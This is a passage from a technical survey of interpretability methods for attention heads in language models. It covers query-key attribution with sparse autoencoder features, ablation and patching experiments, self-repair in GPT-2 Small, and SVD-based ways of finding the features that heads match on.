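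In GPT-2 Small, the decomposition gave a result closer to the textbook account of induction heads. Ge and colleagues used a sentence that contains "WebM" twice and asked why an induction head at the second "Web" attends to the first "M". The top pairs had a "Web" feature in the query and a "previous token was Web" feature in the key. Luger and colleagues describe this as the typical pair for a head that copies literally. The rhyming head they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku has a pair of the same form, but for sounds instead of words. A feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches one for a line break that follows an "ee" sound.

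### "Aunt Mary Sue" and independent matches

One attention score can contain several unrelated matches. Kamath and colleagues lengthened the name in the text, so that it first mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary". The model continued with "Sue". In the scores of the heads involved, "Mary" features in the query matched "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, which is ordinary induction. Separately, "name of aunt/uncle" features in the query matched "name of aunt/uncle" features in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", were not strong.

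A table with two large entries on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere has a rank of at least 2, meaning that the head needs at least two independent directions to match queries with keys. If it had only one, each query feature would have a single number $u_f$, each key feature a single number $v_g$, and every term would be the product $u_f v_g$. If the terms for both matches were nonzero, all four numbers would be nonzero, and so would the cross terms.

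The two matches add together, so the score at "Sue" is higher than either would make it alone. A token that follows "Mary" in some other context would get part of the score, and so would the name of a different aunt. Someone who knew only the total couldn't tell these cases apart. Kamath and colleagues still call this two-match picture "a dramatic oversimplification", because they saw several other kinds of pairs contribute to the same scores.

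The same heads can also attend to the same word because of different features. Ge and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model completes with "Mary", and then the same sentence with the first two names swapped. The same heads copied "Mary" in both cases. In the first, they attended to it through a feature for a person or thing named right after "and". In the second, "Mary" comes before "and", so this feature is absent, and the heads attended to it through a feature for the likely main topic of the text. Earlier work on this task had identified the heads but did not separate the two versions. Ge and colleagues compared individual sentences, and they warn that their analysis may not carry over to other inputs.

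### Thousands of small terms

A real attention score has far more terms than the four in the worked example. In the SAEs that Ge and colleagues trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, about 60 features are active at each token at the input to the layer with the induction head. With 60 features at each of the two tokens, a single head's score for that pair of tokens has about 3,600 feature pairs.

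Most of the terms are small, but they can add up. If the ten largest terms total 4 and the other 3,590 average only 0.001, the small ones contribute another 3.6. A short list of top pairs may therefore give a sensible reason for the attention and still leave out nearly half the score. In other cases, hundreds of positive and negative terms cancel, and the top pairs alone account for the total. It is worth comparing the sum of the listed terms with the full score before trusting the labels.

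Searching for the largest pairwise weights in the head, without looking at individual prompts, also involves too many candidates. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that a dictionary of 24,576 features gives 24,576² possible pairs, or about 604 million. For each attention feature it tries to describe, the paper first cuts these to 10,000 candidates by taking the 100 best query features for each key feature it has kept, then selects the pairs that matter.

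Large weights can also mislead. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* points out that the weight doesn't account for how strong the features usually are or whether they ever occur in the same text in the right order. Two features might even be close together in a head's query-key space because they never occur together in that order, since their overlap then does no harm. Such a pair would have a large weight but no effect on attention.

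The weights still contain useful information. Liu and Deng used them to pick out features that should direct a head's attention to a small set of others. They removed each one on a text where it was strongly active, and compared the effect with removing another feature of similar size at the same position. The typical change in the head's attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large for the selected features, depending on the model and layer. For features selected as attractive keys, it was 9 to 37 times as large. The selected features had the most extreme weights, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary features.

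The 2024 project also tried to find out how many pairs a layer needs. It trained one dictionary for queries and one for keys in three layers of GPT-2 Small, then learned a mask that deletes pairs while keeping the attention patterns nearly the same. Of about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head, the mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000, or less than 0.1%. That figure overstates the reduction, because 80% to 95% of the features in these dictionaries were dead and deleting their pairs had no effect. Among the live features, the mask removed 80% to 90% of the pairs. This is still a large reduction, but tens of thousands of pairs per layer are too many for a person to read.

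### Bias terms and standing preferences

Of the three groups of terms that involve the bias, two ($w_{fb}$ and $w_{bb}$) contain nothing specific to the key position. Apart from the normalization factor, they add the same amount to every key's score, which doesn't change the softmax output. These terms may rank near the top of a list sorted by size without affecting where the head attends.

For the same reason, the sign of a score means little by itself. Liu and Deng found that average scores between features in Llama-3.1-8B are negative in almost every layer. The heads still distribute all of their attention, since only the differences between scores affect how it is distributed.

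The third group, $w_{bg}$, pairs the bias in the query with features in the key. It does affect attention, in the same way whatever the current token is. In the worked example, suppose the query bias matches feature C with a weight of 0.4. This adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the score for every query, which increases the head's attention to positions where C is active.

Such preferences are easy to find in real heads. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, the query bias matched generic name features in the key, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names in any text. Ge and colleagues describe a head in an early layer of GPT-2 Small that attends to square brackets regardless of the current token, and trace this mainly to a bias term. It would be wrong to explain that head by what the query "looks for", because its attention to brackets doesn't depend on anything specific to the query.

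The dictionary partly determines what counts as bias. If an SAE learns a feature that is active on nearly every token, that feature can act as a constant, and the standing preference will be attributed to it. Ge and colleagues removed the constant from their SAEs to simplify the analysis, so anything constant in the stream had to go into features or the error.

### Errors on both sides

The unlabelled errors enter the score through both the query and the key. Suppose one direction dominates a match, and the features and bias account for 90% of the stream along that direction at each position. The readable terms then give 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score, and the remaining 19% comes from terms that involve an error.

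The share that an SAE misses also tends to grow with depth. In Ge and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 Small, the features accounted for 99% of the variance in the stream entering the first layer, but only about 85% in the last. These averages are a poor guide to any particular head, because a head reads only a few dozen directions of the stream and the error may lie mostly within or mostly outside them. A dictionary with a small overall error can still miss the one property that a head matches on. The largest entry in the table is then an error term, leaving that part of the score unexplained.

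Liu and Deng leave the error out because, they argue, a well-trained SAE captures the dominant structure of the stream. This argument is reasonable for comparing thousands of features across layers, but weaker for explaining one score on one prompt, where a single unlabelled term may determine the result.

### The choice of dictionary

The ranking of the terms depends on the dictionary, even though the total score does not. Suppose a second dictionary has three narrower features in place of A and three in place of C, all of them active and each with a third of the original effect. The term of 3 in the worked example then becomes nine terms of about 0.33, and the unchanged term of −1 for B and D becomes the largest in magnitude. The score is still 2.3 and the head hasn't changed, but a reader of the new list would conclude that the main thing to explain is why B and D lower the score.

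Grouping features with related labels helps, and Kamath and colleagues report their results for groups such as the "name of aunt/uncle" features. But the grouping becomes part of the explanation, and it relies on labels that may be wrong or too broad. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists dependence on feature quality as a drawback of all circuits built from SAE or transcoder features. In a QK attribution, a misleading label on either the query or the key feature is enough to make the explanation of the pair wrong.

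A larger dictionary doesn't determine which features are the right ones. Luger and colleagues use 10 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which makes 100 trillion possible pairs per head. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole residual stream, including much that a given layer's heads don't use, and its training doesn't specifically favor separating the properties that a head matches on.

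The 2024 project trained its dictionaries mainly to reproduce attention patterns, and they were much smaller. In one layer, only 144 query features and 524 key features stayed in use, with 14 to 20 active at a time on each side, so each score has about 200 to 400 pairs instead of 3,600. Some pairs were easy to interpret. For example, in a head that copies names, one key feature for names matched several query features, including one for titles that a name should follow. But the features were active on a larger share of tokens than those of ordinary SAEs, and many features and pairs seemed "extremely opaque".

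## Testing an explanation of attention by intervention

The terms of a QK attribution add up to the attention score by construction, so their sum is no evidence that the model depends on the highest-ranked matches. To test this, researchers change something inside the model and compare the result with what the explanation predicts. Interventions range from removing a whole head to changing a single feature only in the queries or keys of the heads under study.

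### Removing a head

Ablating, or removing, a head means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the prompt. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) used mean ablation to study how GPT-2 Small picks "Mary" in sentences like the one about John and Mary at the store. Zero ablation had given noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a constant. The averages came from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so the replacement still signals that the head is outputting a name, but not which one.

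Ablating a single head is easy to get wrong because the heads in a layer share one output matrix. Code that zeroes a head-sized slice after this matrix removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences on a copying task in GPT-2 Small. The effects computed with the faulty code had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

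Done correctly, ablation shows that a head's output affected the model's behavior on the prompts tested. It can't show why the head attended where it did, because it removes all the information the head carried, whichever position it came from. If ablating a head stops the model from repeating "Sally", the head may have attended to the name, or it may have supplied something else that the copying depends on.

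### Patching an output or a pattern

Patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on another. If the two prompts differ in a single respect, any change in the model's output should come from that difference.

The result of a patch can depend on its direction. Noising inserts an output from the altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and denoising inserts an output from the original prompt into a run on the altered one. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Noising one changes nothing, because the other still works, but denoising one is enough to restore the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising one removes the answer, but denoising one doesn't restore it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directions on the "Mary" task, using the logit of the correct name minus that of the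 wrong one. For one of the main heads that copy the name, noising lowered this difference by only 0.29, while denoising raised it by 2.58. For heads that detect the repeated name, noising had the larger effect. Denoising them did almost nothing, since the altered prompt contained no repeated name to detect.

A head's patched output can differ from the original because the head attended to different positions or because it read different values from the same positions. Researchers can separate these causes by changing only the attention weights and keeping the values fixed. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gives every position up to the current one an equal weight. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) uses a gentler version that adds $\log \lambda$ to the scores of chosen tokens, which multiplies their weights by $\lambda$ before the softmax rescales all the weights to sum to one. With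 $\lambda = 0.5$, a weight of 0.84 on a single chosen token falls to 0.72. Such tests can show that the model needs the head to attend to a token, but not which property of the token attracted the attention.

Path patching comes closer to explaining why a head attends where it does. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used it to replace only what one head contributes to another head's query. They found four earlier heads that steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. The experiment shows where part of the query comes from, but an earlier head's whole contribution may contain many features.

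Patches can also transfer more information than the researcher intended. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested heads that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needs for arithmetic with times. Restoring the leading head's normal output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. A second test showed that the heads carried something about the prompt in general, but gave no sign that they carried the requested operation. When Quirke moved their outputs from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, while a control patch between prompts with the same operation produced a rise of 1.338.

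### Changing a feature only where a head reads it

To test a QK attribution directly, we change a feature in the copy of the residual stream that a head uses to compute its keys, and leave the stream itself alone. The head's values stay the same, and so does everything that other heads and the MLPs read. If we multiply the activation of feature $g$ at key position $j$ by $\alpha$, with the normalization factor fixed, the score changes by

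$$\Delta s_{ij} = (\alpha - 1)\, a_g^{(j)}\, \frac{q_i \cdot W_K d_g}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The change is proportional to everything in the query that matches this feature, including the query bias. Changing a query feature works the same way, except that it can alter the scores of all key positions at once.

The head in the first worked example has scores of 3, 1 and 0 and attention weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If one feature supplies 2.5 of the first score, removing it ($\alpha = 0$) lowers that score to 0.5 and changes the weights to 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19. The second position now gets the most attention, although its score has not changed. With $\alpha = -1$, the first position's weight falls to 0.04.

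If the attention moves as predicted and the answer changes with it, we have good evidence that the match matters on this prompt. The feature's label could still be wrong. The intervention acts on the feature's direction rather than on the concept in the label, so the head may also respond to another property that lies partly along that direction.

Kamath and colleagues used this kind of intervention on "Aunt Sally" and then on three prompts whose answers their earlier graphs had failed to explain.

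### Moving the correct answer

In the first example, the model was asked when World War II ended and answered "B", for 1945. Options A and C were 1776 and 1865. Kamath and colleagues hypothesized that a "correct answer" feature is active on the tokens for 1945, and that heads at the end of the prompt attend to tokens where this feature is active. On this account, the tokens of option B already carry information about the letter "B", so a head that attends to them can copy it.

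The QK attributions supported the middle step. They also showed a default tendency to attend to correct answers, because the query bias matched "correct answer" features in the key. Features indicating that a multiple-choice answer is due strengthened this tendency.

The team then turned the "correct answer" feature down in the keys across option B, and in further runs also turned it up across option A or option C. The model's choice changed with the feature. The years in the prompt and the values that the heads could copy stayed the same throughout, so the heads were responding to the "correct answer" feature rather than to the number 1945.

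It is still unclear how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that features for 1945 as the end of the war combine with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. But most of the input from other tokens came through unlabelled error nodes, and the researchers could not trace it further. The explanation therefore covers how the model selects an answer it has already marked as correct, but not how it recalls the fact.

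### Suppressing "opposite"

The second prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model answers "grand" (large). An earlier graph had connected "small" features to "large" features. The team had guessed that special heads invert the meaning of what they copy, but had been unable to confirm this or explain how such heads would become active on the right prompts.

Head loadings showed that a limited group of heads carried the connection from "small" to "large". Both "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key contributed to these heads' attention scores. Suppressing the "opposite" features in the query made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing the "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect.

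The model's wrong answers after the intervention were words for "small", as we would expect if it still represented the concept but no longer inverted it. If the intervention had simply broken the model, it could have produced anything. The test concerns only when these heads attend. The separate claim that their OV circuits turn "small" into "large" rests on the head loadings.

### Agreement and disagreement

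The third case is the banana question. The model answers "Yes" for yellow and "No" for red, and different heads carry the information from "banana" each time. The researchers expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

QK attributions showed why the two prompts used different heads. In one group, which the team calls concordance heads, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key contribute positively to the attention score, and "red" and "banana" contribute negatively. The signs are reversed in the other group, the discordance heads. Concordance heads attend from the color to "banana" when the color fits, and their OV circuit then writes a "plausible property" feature. Discordance heads do so when the color doesn't fit, and their OV circuit writes a "discordant statement" feature.

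To test this, Kamath and colleagues kept the yellow prompt and changed only the queries of these heads, turning one "yellow" feature down and one "red" feature up. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even when the intervention was moderate. This is the most convincing of the three tests, because the explanation predicted opposite changes in two groups of heads as well as a new answer.

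The same heads behaved the same way on two other prompts, "18+5=23?" and the false "18+6=23?". The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which don't depend on the prompt, skew positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Matching and mismatching heads should differ in this way, and calculating the eigenvalues doesn't require a feature dictionary.

The team had to steer the concordance heads harder to turn "No" into "Yes" than the discordance heads to turn "Yes" into "No". They suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement and that all the checks must pass, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 without doing the multiplication. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Scaling up the output of a single concordance head was also enough to flip the answer, which is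 hard to reconcile with a rule that every check must pass. The same multiplier also changes a larger output by more, so the asymmetry may partly reflect the sizes of the heads' outputs.

### Self-repair

In the "Aunt Sally" test, Kamath and colleagues steered roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to steer fewer than half as many, probably because later heads could no longer compensate.

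Researchers call such compensation self-repair, and they first documented it on the "Mary" task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues ablated the three heads that normally copy the name and found that other heads, which had contributed little before, took over much of the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported compensation between whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for the model to learn backups.

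Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single heads on ordinary text. They ablated a head and compared the fall in the correct token's logit with the amount the head had added directly to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair makes up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

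Some of this repair needs no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by its size, $S$. Removing a useful head usually makes the stream smaller, and the division then amplifies everything that is left. If $S'$ is the new size and $D$ the head's direct contribution, and the replacement contributes nothing, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

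With a logit of 15, a contribution of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in size therefore offsets more than half of the lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

Two heads in GPT-2 Small also contribute to self-repair. They normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to output, and they lower it less once the name-copying heads are removed, because the model then predicts that name less strongly. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the "Mary" task to these two heads.

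### Backups or counterweights

Recent studies disagree about whether the remaining heads respond when others are removed or continue what they were already doing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat them as backups. Removing the three main heads on the "Mary" task lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held those eight at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57.

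They find backups by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already ablated, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. Given one known backup and one other head, this ranking puts the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Head loadings also come from the intact model. A head that doesn't yet attend to "Sally" has a loading near zero, so choosing heads by their loadings is likely to miss backups that attend to it only after the main heads are ablated.

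Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that an apparent backup is usually a counterweight, a component that was already offsetting part of another's effect. Suppose a main component adds 3 to the answer and a later one subtracts half of whatever the main one adds, leaving 1.5. Removing the main component also removes the subtraction, so the answer loses 1.5 instead of 3, although no other component has taken over.

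A backup that switches on should do nothing until the main signal is weak, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore set the main neurons for true-or-false judgements to several strengths between normal and fully reversed in four models, and measured 81 later components. For 68 of them, the contribution rose or fell reliably with the main signal, and 52 of these worked against it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at other strengths fairly well. On the "Mary" task, seven of the ten heads they could test also behaved as counterweights.

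This explains a good deal, but it comes mainly from one kind of judgement at one token, and the team had selected the components for their links to words about truth. Gong and colleagues' freezing experiment can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight, because a counterweight held at its original output would keep subtracting and also lower the score. The frozen attention patterns in the "Aunt Sally" test have the same limitation. The documented backups may also be a mixed group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight have about the same effect with or without the main heads, while the effect of a fourth grows from 0.05 to 0.31 without them.

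A small effect from removing a head, or from disturbing it more mildly, doesn't show that the head was unimportant. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that Pythia-410M compensated even when some heads were left running with their weights stored at a crude 4-bit precision.

### Judging a test

Five checks help to decide how much an intervention on attention has shown.

1. Look at the attention pattern as well as the answer. The steered heads should attend less to the predicted token, and it should be clear where the attention went. If the answer changes while the pattern stays put, the explanation of the attention has not passed the test.

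2. Measure the answer on a continuous scale, such as a logit difference or log-probability. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right, so an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its accuracy.

3. Compare the effect with controls. Good ones are a change of the same size to an unrelated feature, and the same change in random heads from the same layers, on prompts that played no part in choosing the heads. For patches, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds a donor prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens. A second task is worth including. Huang's five selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 on copying, against 0.029 for random heads, but they also affected arithmetic. In a larger run, the difference between the two tasks was no greater than chance could explain (p = 0.274).

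4. Ask how hard the researchers had to push, and on how many heads. In an ordinary SAE, features never have negative activations, so steering a feature below zero puts the head in a state that no text would produce. A change within the feature's normal range is better evidence. Ahmad and colleagues point out that standard ablations leave this to chance, since replacing an activation with zero or an average can be a small change on one prompt and a huge one on the next.

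5. Repeat the test with the other heads' attention patterns frozen. If the effect appears only then, the match does influence these heads, but the model can manage without it. If the effect is just as large without freezing, the model depends on the match for that prompt.

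## Finding query-key matches without a trained feature dictionary

Kamath and colleagues intervened on features from an SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the residual stream and so may not separate the properties a head matches on. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, add that SAEs learn only from activations, not from the model's weights.

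Training an SAE on queries and keys instead would not solve the problem. Suppose the best match for a query has a score of 3 and two other tokens have scores of −5 and −9. Those two tokens then get attention weights of about 0.0003 and 0.000006, which are both negligible. But their keys may differ a lot, and an SAE trained to reconstruct keys would use up features representing the difference. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* made this argument in 2024. Several groups have since looked for matches without a ready-made dictionary, and their methods differ mainly in what the researcher has to know beforehand.

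### Comparing keys that match with keys that don't

Lee and colleagues start from a property that they suspect a head of matching on. For each query $q$ they take keys $k_+$ that share the property with it and keys $k_-$ that don't, and keep everything else as similar as possible. Then they average the product of query and key over each group and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_-^\top]$$

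They call this matrix a contrastive covariance. The sum of its diagonal is how much sharing the property raises the dot product of query and key on average. The full matrix also shows which directions produce the rise.

Take queries and keys of two numbers, each either 1 or −1. The first number encodes the property of interest, so it agrees with the query in matching keys and disagrees in the others. The second encodes something else that tends to agree in both groups, with an average product of 0.6. If the two properties are independent, then

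$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second property raises scores in both groups, so it cancels out.

In a real head, properties don't line up with single coordinates. Lee and colleagues therefore use a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

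$$\Delta C = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The $u_k$ are perpendicular directions in query space, the $v_k$ are the same in key space, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the size of the $k$-th piece. Their estimate of the property's rank is the number of pieces needed to reach 99% of the matrix's total squared size. The directions in those pieces span the subspaces that encode the property.

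The researchers first tested the method on single heads they had trained to find the one item out of 16 that shared two hidden properties with a cue. The method recovered the rank of both properties as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. In smaller heads, the two properties overlapped and the estimates were inaccurate. Even a head with enough dimensions could split one property into several independent parts, so a property as the researcher defines it may not match the units the head uses.

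To test the subspaces causally, they exchange the relevant part of two keys and leave the rest alone. If $P$ projects onto the property's key subspace, the keys at positions $a$ and $b$ become

$$\tilde{k}_a = k_a + P(k_b - k_a), \qquad \tilde{k}_b = k_b + P(k_a - k_b)$$

In the toy heads, exchanging both properties moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one.

The language models were Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues studied heads that attend to the items of a requested category in a list. They wrote 2,000 prompts with such lists and picked the three heads that best separated the requested items from the rest. $\Delta C$ had rank 1 for each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, which gave one direction per category. On 1,000 test prompts, exchanging keys within these five directions shifted attention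 from one category to another much more than exchanging them within five random directions. Some attention didn't shift, so these heads also match on something that the five directions don't capture.

The rank of 1 may be partly due to the set-up. All the prompts for one category ask for the same thing, so the query probably varies little between them. If it were constant, $\Delta C$ would be the outer product of that query and the difference between the average keys, which has rank 1 in any head. The exchange test does not have this problem. In a second experiment, on heads that look up which box an object is in, the ranks were 2 or 3 for the order of the boxes and 9 or 10 for the identity of the object.

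The subspaces also let us divide up an attention score. Since the score is linear in the query, we can project the query onto one property's subspace, then project what is left onto the next, and compute a score from each part and from the remainder. The remainder's score is the part that the known properties leave unexplained. If the subspaces overlap, the property projected out first gets the shared part.

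The main limitation is that a researcher has to think of the property first. In the World War II question, the method could have confirmed that heads match on "correct answer", but only if the researcher already suspected it.

### When singular vectors are features

We can also apply an SVD to the QK circuit itself, which needs neither prompts nor a suspected property. The attention score becomes

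$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

Each term is large only if the stream at the query position points along $u_k$ and the stream at the key position points along $v_k$. A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 such terms, far fewer than the thousands of feature pairs in a typical QK attribution, so treating each term as a match between one query feature and one key feature would leave out most of those pairs.

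The trouble is that an SVD always returns perpendicular directions, and a model with more features than dimensions can't keep all its features perpendicular. Even perpendicular features are ambiguous when two matches are equally strong. Suppose a head matches feature $x_1$ with $y_1$ and $x_2$ with $y_2$, all of length one, with the two $x$'s perpendicular to each other and the two $y$'s as well. Then

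$$x_1y_1^\top + x_2y_2^\top = \tfrac12 (x_1+x_2)(y_1+y_2)^\top + \tfrac12 (x_1-x_2)(y_1-y_2)^\top$$

Both sides are valid SVDs of the same matrix, once we rescale the vectors on the right to length one. If the two matches were for "Mary" and "John", the SVD could return "Mary plus John" and "Mary minus John" instead. An induction head that treated every token alike would be an extreme case of this ambiguity.

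Franco and colleagues asked when singular vectors line up with features anyway. They trained a toy model that stores 20 features in 10 dimensions, with one attention head that had to attend whenever a particular feature $x$ was in the query and another feature $y$ was in the key. After training, the head's matrix had a single large singular value, and its singular vectors pointed along the two features. The two features had also become perpendicular to all the others. For a head that learns one such match among fixed features, they prove that training ends with

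$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y$$

where $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $x_m x_m^\top$ over all query features $x_m$, and $\Sigma_Y$ is the same for key features. If the features spread evenly in all directions, both matrices are multiples of the identity and the alignment is exact. Otherwise the singular vectors tilt away from the features. When Franco and colleagues made the toy features about as uneven as SAE features in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75. A cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees, so the alignment is clear but loose.

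Alignment also held in a larger toy model with 20 matches, although each match had a different strength, which avoids the ambiguity between equal matches. When a head had more features to match than dimensions, some features shared directions, but most singular vectors still aligned with a feature.

We don't know the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction instead. If singular vectors are features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms of the sum should account for the attention. They subtracted the average score of the other positions, since only differences between scores matter, and counted the terms needed to reach the remaining score. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough for the heads they examined, and the number fell over the course of training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the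 singular values removed the effect, so it doesn't come from a few large singular values. The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values, so keeping only a head's top directions could discard the match that matters.

This is good evidence that the SVD finds directions that matter to the head. It is weaker evidence that each direction is a single feature, because a mixture of features that usually occur together would also give a sum with few terms. Some heads did not become this sparse, perhaps because some of them match on more features.

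### Several functions in one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used singular directions to separate the functions of one component. They apply an SVD to the QK and OV circuits of each head and to the MLP weights, and give every direction a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. Then they adjust the masks to keep the model's predictions $p$ nearly unchanged with as few directions as possible:

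$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_m\big) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a direction. In the OV circuits and MLPs, the method replaces whatever the mask removes with its value on a slightly altered prompt, so that later layers still receive input close to what they normally receive. In the QK circuit, this replacement would mix scores from two prompts in one softmax, so the masks only scale directions down.

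The team tested the method on three standard tasks, including the "Mary" task and one on gendered pronouns. A small share of the directions closely reproduced the model's behavior, and individual name-copying heads used several directions for overlapping functions. Scaling certain directions pushed the model towards "he" or "she", but this intervention concerns what components write and doesn't test where heads attend.

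Each mask is also specific to a task, and its training rewards any small set of directions that works. Training on a different task may select other directions in the same head. Ahmad and colleagues fold the biases into the matrices before the SVD, so one direction can combine a head's preference for certain keys regardless of the query with a match that depends on the query.

### Tracing a match back to its source

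Singular directions on their own don't show which earlier component wrote the matching information. ACC++, a method from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, adds this. For a head that attends strongly from position $i$ to position $j$, it takes four steps:

1. Split the stream at the query position into the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs.
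2. Project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight.
4. Remove candidates, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

ACC++ applies the same procedure on the key side, removing a signal from all key positions at once. It then moves to the heads that supplied the signals and repeats the steps until it has a graph for the whole prompt. Building the graph takes a single run of the model.

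The third step takes the softmax into account. Suppose a candidate adds $c_m$ to the score of each position $m$, and let $A_{im}(t)$ be the attention weights when all scores are multiplied by $t$. The candidate's contribution is

$$\int_0^1 A_{ij}(t)\Big(c_j - \sum_{m \le i} A_{im}(t)\, c_m\Big)\,dt$$

A signal that raises every score equally contributes nothing. The contributions of all candidates add up to the attention weight on position $j$ minus the weight it would get if attention were spread evenly. An earlier version of the method used scores from before the softmax and picked up many components that made no difference. For a pronoun task in Gemma-2 2B, the new version reduced the average graph from 806 edges to 7.

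The threshold is between 1.5 and 2.5 times the weight each position would get if attention were spread evenly. With 20 positions and a factor of 2.5, the threshold is 0.125, so a head with a weight of 0.84 has to lose most of it to fall below the threshold. The choice of factor is a rule of thumb, and a lower factor gives larger graphs.

To label a signal, a language model reads the 40 token pairs where the signal is strongest and writes a short description. A judge model then checks whether the description fits 20 of those pairs better than 20 random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, respectively. Guessing would give 0.5, and SAE features had reached 0.76 in earlier work. Passing the test therefore only means that a label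 works better than guessing.

Franco and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An MLP in layer 17 adds a signal at "is", labeled "geographic associations", that makes a head in the next layer attend to "Dallas". The head then moves information about Austin to the end of the prompt. This is a useful account of one attention step, but ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to a place at that point. Another label in the same graph, "predictable continuations", explains very little.

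The signals are chosen so that removing them lowers the attention weight they explain, so that drop alone doesn't show that they affect the model's answer. On the "Mary" task, removing them from the running model affected performance more than removing random signals did, although it hardly changed the residual stream.

### Splitting a score by component

A simpler option is to leave out directions altogether. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, hold the query fixed and split the score by the components that wrote to the key position. If $o_c^{(j)}$ is what component $c$ wrote at position $j$, then

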